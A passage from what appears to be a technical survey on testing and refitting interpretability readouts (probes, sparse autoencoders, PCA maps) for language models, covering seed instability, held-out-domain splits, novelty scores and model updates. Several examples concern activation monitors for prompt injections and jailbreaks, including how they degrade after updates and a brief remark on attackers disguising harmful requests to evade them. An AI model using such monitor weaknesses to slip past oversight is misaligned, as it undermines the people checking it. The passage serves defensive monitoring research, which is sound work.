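If all four kinds of message are equally common, the original toxicity feature has an AUROC of 1. Each rotated feature has an AUROC of 0.875 (for the second, low values indicate toxicity), so there is no reason to prefer either based on the labels. Suppose all toxic messages in new data are in lower case and all harmless ones are in capitals. The first rotated feature is then 0.71 for every message and has an AUROC of 0.5, while the second has an AUROC of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly on both datasets. A probe that uses both entries is also perfect with either dictionary, because subtracting the second rotated entry from the first recovers toxicity.

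The features of an actual SAE can't be rotated this freely, because its codes are usually non-negative and its training favours few active entries. In the example, the original code has one active entry per message on average and the rotated code has 1.25, so training for sparsity would favour the original. The argument shows only that features can change meaning while reconstruction stays the same.

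Gupte and colleagues also found this in practice. They trained language models for five rounds on text the models had generated themselves, and trained control models on real text. An SAE from before this training reconstructed the later activations worse and worse. Training the SAE further on the new activations mostly fixed this. In Pythia-160M, however, probes that used only the best one, two or five features still did worse than in the controls, while probes that used the whole code did about as well. The information was still there but was spread over more features. In Gemma-2-2B, further training also restored most of the performance that probes on a few features had lost. The test changed the model instead of just its inputs, and each model went through the five rounds only once.

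### The SAE's own training text

An SAE uses its limited number of features for patterns that are common in its training text, so a concept that matters in a new setting may have no clear feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) addressed this problem by training SAEs on medical text instead of broad text. Their features were more specific and easier to interpret than the medical features of a general-purpose SAE.

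*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, describes a similar problem with a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier work had found a direction in chat models' activations that is linked to refusing requests. An SAE trained on web text couldn't rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. Its most relevant feature was too broad and changed the model's behaviour less effectively than the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat data rebuilt the direction better and had more useful refusal features. Both SAEs were trained on the same model's activations, so the first SAE's missing feature was due to its training text and isn't evidence that the model lacked the concept.

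*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compared SAEs for GPT-2 on words with several meanings. SAEs trained on text from the test's own domain had higher precision but lower recall than those trained on general text. A specialised SAE may therefore suit a researcher who knows what kind of prompt to expect, but it is riskier when prompts are unpredictable.

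### Retraining with another seed

An SAE's features depend on its random starting weights, even when the training text is the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed, the number that determines these weights, and matched up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Features depended more on the seed in TopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs, and in larger dictionaries than in smaller ones.

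Some features found in only one of the two SAEs were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A clear description therefore doesn't show that the model itself uses a feature, and a concept with no feature in one SAE may have one in another.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because these dictionaries were smaller. Most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

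Removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity. The unstable features were also more often about surface details such as fragments of words. They weren't simply noise, though, because a classifier that learned to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, so different seeds put them in similar regions of the activation space. The SAEs seem to divide these regions into features differently, much like the two dictionaries in the rotation example.

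The training text can also affect stability. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trained SAEs on several text collections with two seeds each. Gerasimov and colleagues summarise that the seeds agreed better when the text came from the model itself. They also built a dictionary from features that recurred across many seeds, and after brief further training it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

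A researcher who wants to rely on one feature can train a second SAE and see whether the feature reappears. If it doesn't, its exact boundary probably depends partly on chance, which is a good reason to prefer a probe. A feature that reappears may still fail on new prompts, because two SAEs trained on the same English text could both learn a "living room" feature that doesn't activate on French descriptions of living rooms.

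## Testing a readout before use, and deciding when to refit it

Training a second SAE is one way to check a feature before relying on it. The procedure below applies to all readouts and can reveal many failures on new prompts before use. Here, a *domain* is one source or kind of prompt, such as medical exam questions or company emails.

1. State the claim: that the readout agrees with a refit, predicts a label, or describes what the model computes.
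2. Record the source of every prompt, and keep prompts from one source on the same side of any split.
3. Leave out one whole domain at a time, fit to the others, and test on the missing one.
4. Replace part of the fitting set, refit, and measure how far the readout moves.
5. Score each new input for novelty.
6. Decide in advance which results will make the readout abstain and which will lead to a refit.

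The tests a readout needs depend on the claim being made. Comparing a map with a refit requires no labels, but checking label accuracy requires labelled prompts from several domains. A claim about what the model computes also requires an intervention, such as rerunning the model on projected activations.

### Why random splits mislead

Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) fitted linear probes to last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous instructions or commands hidden in an email that an AI agent reads. The data consisted of 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The probes had an AUROC of 0.996 with random splits, but 0.912 when tested each time on a dataset left out of training. In three other models, AUROC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

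After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained, and 11 of these had only one label. For instance, all the Enron emails were harmless, so a probe could learn to classify emails as harmless. A random split puts Enron emails in both the fitting set and the test set, so this shortcut raises the test score. Such shortcuts are easy to learn, since a linear classifier could identify the source dataset from the activations 89% of the time. But single-label datasets don't explain the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both labels.

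A random split estimates a readout's accuracy on more data from the same sources, so a readout meant for new kinds of prompt needs a different split. The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) advises choosing the split to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

A source can be as small as a template or a pair of questions. Tsatsos kept "How can I kill a Python process?" in the same group as "How can I kill a person?" because both contain the alarming word "kill". Tsatsos also chose the layer using only the groups in the fitting set. Choosing it by performance on the held-out group would have made that group part of the fitting process.

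### Per-domain scores and the uncertainty of their average

As a worked example, the table shows the percentage of prompts classified correctly on Fomin's five datasets with both labels. Four contain prompt injections, instructions meant to hijack a model, and the fifth, WildJailbreak, contains attempts to get around a model's safety training.

| Dataset | Dataset represented in the fitting set | Dataset held out | Always guessing the commoner label |
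|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuard | 97.9 | 96.7 | 70 |
| WildJailbreak | Not reported | 78.6 | 91 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 | 60 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 | 63 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 | 50 |
| Average | | 80.0 | 67 |

The average hides a large spread. If new prompts resemble Jayavibhav, the probe will be wrong almost a third of the time. The standard deviation of the five held-out scores is 10.1 points, which gives this 95% interval for the average:

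80.0 ± 2.78 × 10.1 / √5 = 80.0 ± 12.6

The factor 2.78 comes from Student's t distribution and allows for having only five scores. The interval for a sixth dataset is wider, because a single score varies more than an average:

80.0 ± 2.78 × 10.1 × √(1 + 1/5) = 80.0 ± 30.8

This range runs from 49% to above 100%, so the probe could be useless or perfect on the next dataset. Treating each of the almost 26,000 prompts in the five datasets as an independent trial would give a margin of only half a percentage point, but that margin would apply only to accuracy on these five datasets.

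Even the wide intervals are somewhat too narrow. Each probe was fitted to the 16 datasets it wasn't tested on, so any two probes share 15 of them and their scores aren't independent. Tsatsos had the same problem with eight groups of prompts, and therefore relied more on whether results repeated across four model families and a second prompt collection. The datasets also aren't a random sample of future prompts. Fomin warns that if their creators used similar methods, the test will understate the drop in performance in real use.

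It is therefore better to report results for every domain, or at least the worst result along with the average. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports the worst and average results for its truth probes before using them on fine-tuned models.

*Latent Undertow* repeated Fomin's test with 29 datasets and five probe designs. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, compared with about 1 point across random splits. It depended more on which dataset was held out than on which probe was used. A linear probe was right on 7% of ordinary requests to use software tools, while a probe based on the highest-scoring tokens was right on 99.9%. The linear probe caught every attack hidden in tool outputs, while the other caught 7%. Testing on only one of these datasets would have missed one probe's failure. The linear probe had probably learned to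 treat tool use as malicious, and the other to treat it as harmless.

**The threshold may not carry over.** On WildJailbreak, the probe did worse than calling every prompt malicious, which could mean that it ranked the prompts badly or that its threshold was wrong. Comparing AUROC within each dataset with AUROC across the pooled datasets helps to separate these explanations, because pooling also penalises scores that are generally higher in one dataset than in another. For a small network in *Latent Undertow*, AUROC averaged 0.844 within datasets and was 0.747 when they were pooled. Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the original collection caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another.

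*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold without labels, so that the probe flags the same share of prompts in the new dataset as were positive in the fitting set. This works if the share of positives is similar in both datasets. If 50% of the fitting prompts were harmful and 1% of the new ones are, at least 49 of every 50 flagged prompts will be false alarms.

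A classifier that sees only the text is a useful baseline on each held-out domain, because it may do as well as the probe. Tsatsos's probes beat one by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on the original collection, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on the second. Where the margin is only 0.03, the activations add little to what the text already reveals.

### How far the readout moves in a refit

The comparison that Bengio and colleagues made for Nyström placements works for any readout. Fit two versions of the readout, r₁ and r₂, to fitting sets that share a part F and differ in the rest. The yardstick is the average difference between their outputs on F:

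movement = average of ‖r₁(x) − r₂(x)‖ over F

Then take a set N of new inputs, fit the readout with and without them, and measure the average difference on N:

error = average of ‖r(x) − r₊(x)‖ over N

Here r is the readout fitted without N, and r₊ is the readout fitted with N. Comparing them requires aligning the two first if they are maps, or matching their features if they are SAEs. Refitting a probe on N also requires labels for N.

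Suppose a harm probe outputs probabilities, and replacing 10% of its fitting prompts with others of the same kind changes its outputs by 0.02 on average. If adding legal questions to the fitting set changes the outputs on those questions by 0.03, the old probe was already close to the refit on them. A change of 0.25 on French emails after adding them to the fitting set would mean that the old set did not determine how the probe should treat such emails.

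A probe's outputs can stay stable even when refitting changes its weights. Fomin fitted a probe to SAE features, then refitted it repeatedly, leaving out one dataset each time, and recorded how much of each feature's weight remained. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight in at least one refit. Removing all 14 changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated. Comparing outputs is enough for someone who needs only predictions, but explaining a prediction by naming features requires comparing weights too.

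Agreement with a refit can mislead in two ways. First, probes fitted to the same data can pick up the same quirks of that data. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the correlation between the errors of logistic probes on different models fell by 0.043 when the probes were fitted to separate halves of the data instead of the same prompts. Second, the refitting may have been too slight to change the probe much. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) took a probe fitted to general exam questions and trained it further on 19 harder science questions. Accuracy on other science questions went from 67.77% to 67.78% for one model and from 50.74% to 50.95% for another. The original probe may already have worked as well on those questions as a refitted one could, or 19 questions and a very small learning rate may have left it almost unchanged.

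### Three novelty scores

Testing on held-out domains measures how well a readout works on kinds of prompt the researcher already has. Other kinds will appear in use, and a novelty score can flag some of them without labels.

**Residual after projection.** With μ the average fitting activation and the columns of U the directions that PCA keeps, the residual is

residual(h) = ‖(h − μ) − UUᵀ(h − μ)‖

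It measures how much of the activation lies outside the kept directions. It is zero for any activation within them, however extreme.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This measures distance from the average in units of how much the fitting set varies:

distance(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the activations vary along each direction. If the standard deviation is 10 along one direction and 1 along another, moving 10 units from the average gives a distance of 1 along the first and 10 along the second. Computing this distance requires inverting Σ, which is impossible with fewer activations than dimensions and unreliable with only slightly more. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects attacks while a model is generating text, therefore applies PCA first and then stabilizes the covariance estimate. A distance computed after PCA leaves out the residual, so it makes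 sense to use both the distance and the residual score.

**Unexplained similarity.** For a kernel map, the variance from Gaussian process regression measures the similarity that the fitting points don't explain:

u(x) = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the similarities between x and the fitting points, and M is the table of similarities among the fitting points. In the example with fitting points at 0 and 1, the score rises from 0.03 at x = 0.5 to 0.55 at x = 2 and about 1 at x = 5. With a linear kernel on centred activations, the score equals the squared PCA residual when PCA keeps every direction in which the fitting data vary.

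None of these scores has a natural threshold. A common choice is the value that 95% of held-out familiar prompts fall below, which means rejecting 5% of familiar prompts. Applying the threshold to a domain left out of the fitting set shows what share of unfamiliar prompts it catches.

### Sparse autoencoders as novelty detectors

An SAE offers another way to measure novelty, because unfamiliar inputs may activate unusual features. Two 2026 papers tested this on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs. Karmacharya and colleagues measure the angle between an image's SAE code and the mean code for its predicted class, then average the result over several layers. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses one layer and compares how activation is divided among the class's most active features. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images each method detected while rejecting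 5% of familiar ones. The Mahalanobis results come from Karmacharya and colleagues.

| Unfamiliar images | Karmacharya and colleagues | Oh and colleagues | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (similar to familiar classes) | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| NINCO (similar to familiar classes) | 52 | 52 | 51 |
| iNaturalist | 85 | 82 | 79 |
| Textures | 80 | 70 | 61 |
| OpenImage-O | 73 | 74 | 69 |
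| Average | 61 | 59 | 55 |

SAEs helped most on textures and hardly at all on images similar to the familiar classes, where every method missed about half the images or more. Karmacharya and colleagues also detected 92% to 97% of images of handwritten digits, clothing and chest X-rays, and including these easy cases raises their average to 74%. The advantage also depends on the model. On another transformer, a variant of Mahalanobis distance detected 59% of unfamiliar images, compared with 56% for Oh and colleagues' method.

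Prompts to a language model usually have no predicted class to compare with. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, instead test whether a text belongs to a chosen subject area, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They keep the ten most active features at each layer, leaving out very common ones, and learn which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. In a simple version of the test, averaged over 12 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar text, features from single layers gave an AUROC of 0.845, and pairs of features from neighbouring layers gave 0.916. The pairs still had a false-positive rate of 39% at a true-positive rate of 95%.

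Their full method did well on some datasets where familiar and unfamiliar texts differ only in topic or intent. It did poorly with the smaller model on CLINC150, which divides user requests into 150 narrow intents. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the SAE features are too coarse to tell such intents apart. A detector could therefore miss a switch from lost cards to blocked cards even if it flags one from banking to cooking.

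*At the Edge of Understanding* combines reconstruction error with the surprise of each active feature:

score(h) = ‖h − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on 1% of examples gets a weight of 4.6, and one active on 20% gets 1.4. In a small model trained on stories without typos, putting a typo in every word raised the number of active features by nearly 30%. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting typos in 5% of the words of exam questions lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0% and raised the number of active features. This link between averages is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the score can identify the individual questions the model will get wrong.

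### What novelty scores miss

Novelty scores can't detect a change in the labels alone, such as a new policy on which requests to refuse, because the activations stay the same. They also fail if attackers learn to phrase harmful requests so that the activations look like those of harmless requests.

A novelty score computed from a readout's output can also miss changes in directions the readout ignores. A probe's output doesn't change when an activation moves at right angles to w, and a map's coordinates don't change when the activation moves along a direction PCA dropped. It is therefore safer to compute novelty from the full activation. Such movement may be harmless for a probe that still predicts the right label, but it is a serious problem for a projection that is supposed to describe what the model computes.

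Conversely, a readout can be right about very unfamiliar inputs, so a high novelty score is a reason to check an input but not evidence that the readout is wrong about it. Fomin's datasets were all easy to tell apart, yet when the dataset being tested was held out, accuracy was 99.6% on one collection of ordinary questions and 42.8% on one collection of harmful requests.

Before having a readout abstain on inputs above a novelty threshold, a researcher should compare its error rates above and below that threshold on held-out domains. If the rates are similar, abstaining will reject inputs without making the remaining answers more accurate. If errors are much more common above the threshold, it makes sense to pass those inputs to a person or a larger model.

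The share of flagged inputs can also show when to consider a refit. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar prompts should flag about 50 of 1,000, give or take about 7 if the prompts are independent. A count of 100 would strongly suggest that the prompts have changed.

Because novelty scores can't detect changed labels, the researcher also needs to label a random sample of new prompts regularly, including ones that look ordinary. Suppose the readout had an error rate of 5% in testing. If the researcher investigates whenever the readout is wrong on at least 10 of 100 sampled prompts, they will get a false alarm about 3% of the time and catch a rise to 15% about 94% of the time. If harmful prompts are rare, a random sample will contain few of them, so the researcher should also label a separate sample of prompts with high harm scores.

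### When the model itself changes

Updating the model can also make a readout unreliable, even if the prompts and labels stay the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. These included quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The table shows how often AUROC fell by at least 0.05 and how often it ended below 0.70, across 2,520 combinations of model, property, layer, update and random seed.

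| Update | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

The frequency of large drops also depended on the property being detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for those that detect harmful requests and 8% for those that tell unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC understates the damage to a monitor that must give few false alarms. For harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

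Tsatsos found that probes fitted to four base models, which had no chat training, worked about as well on versions that their developers had trained for chat or that DeepSeek had trained on another model's reasoning. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos used XSTest, the same prompt collection that Duan used for the most stable property, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to, and Tsatsos's result is weak evidence about probes for personal information.

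A probe's threshold can stop working even when its AUROC is stable. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes already flagged many harmless prompts that sound harmful, and the share of these prompts they flagged rose to between 38% and 68% on the models trained on reasoning.

SAEs can also carry over from a base model to its chat version, but they don't always. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on base Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as an SAE trained on that version. In the same work, an SAE trained on base Gemma 2B reconstructed the activations of Gemma 2B's chat version poorly.

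When Duan refitted probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. The old probes could often be repaired without labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a map A from the new activations h′ to the old ones. The probe then scores a new activation as

w·(Ah′) + b

By Duan's criterion, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion is lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or end above 0.70, but the typical recovery was much better. For personal information, the best repaired probes had a median AUROC of about 0.86, the same as before the update.

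Moving a probe to an entirely different model is harder. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also aligns the models' activations using unlabelled text, and finds that probes based on the difference between class averages transfer best. Closer alignment doesn't guarantee better transfer, so a transferred probe still needs to be tested on labelled prompts.

### Refitting, adding data or reweighting

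The right repair depends on what changed and on which data are available.

| Repair | What it requires | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | A few labelled new inputs, or a known share of positives | A poor ranking of new inputs |
| Reweighting old data | Unlabelled new inputs, and old inputs similar to all of them | A missing kind of input, or changed labels |
| Adding data and refitting | Examples of the new kind, with labels for a probe | Old labels that no longer apply |
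| Refitting from scratch | Enough current data, with current labels for a probe | Information missing from the activations |
| Realigning activations | The same unlabelled inputs run through the old and new models | Changed inputs or labels |

Reweighting gives each old input x the weight p_new(x) / p_old(x), so that kinds of input that have become more common count for more. If the fitting set was half medical and half legal but 90% of new prompts are medical, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. These uneven weights make 1,000 prompts only about as informative as 610 equally weighted ones. If computer code makes up 20% of new prompts and none of the fitting set, reweighting cannot make up for the missing code.

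Fomin tried seven ways to improve results on held-out datasets, including three kinds of reweighting. The seven methods changed overall performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, far less than the 8.4-point gap. Fomin had no data from the held-out dataset to guide the weights, which made this harder than reweighting towards known traffic. But datasets this easy to tell apart probably overlap too little for reweighting to help much.

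Adding data is usually the better choice when a kind of prompt is missing. By Checkervarty's figures, 7 to 11 conversations of a single kind are enough for half the gain, which suggests that a set small enough to label by hand can help a probe considerably. A map or SAE needs no labels, and landmarks can keep an existing map roughly in place while new points are added.

Refitting from scratch is necessary when a new definition makes the old labels wrong. After a model update, realignment is worth trying before collecting labels if the old model is still available. The researcher has to repeat the held-out-domain test after any repair. A domain used for the repair no longer counts as held out, so at least one labelled domain is worth keeping out of fitting, threshold selection and repair.
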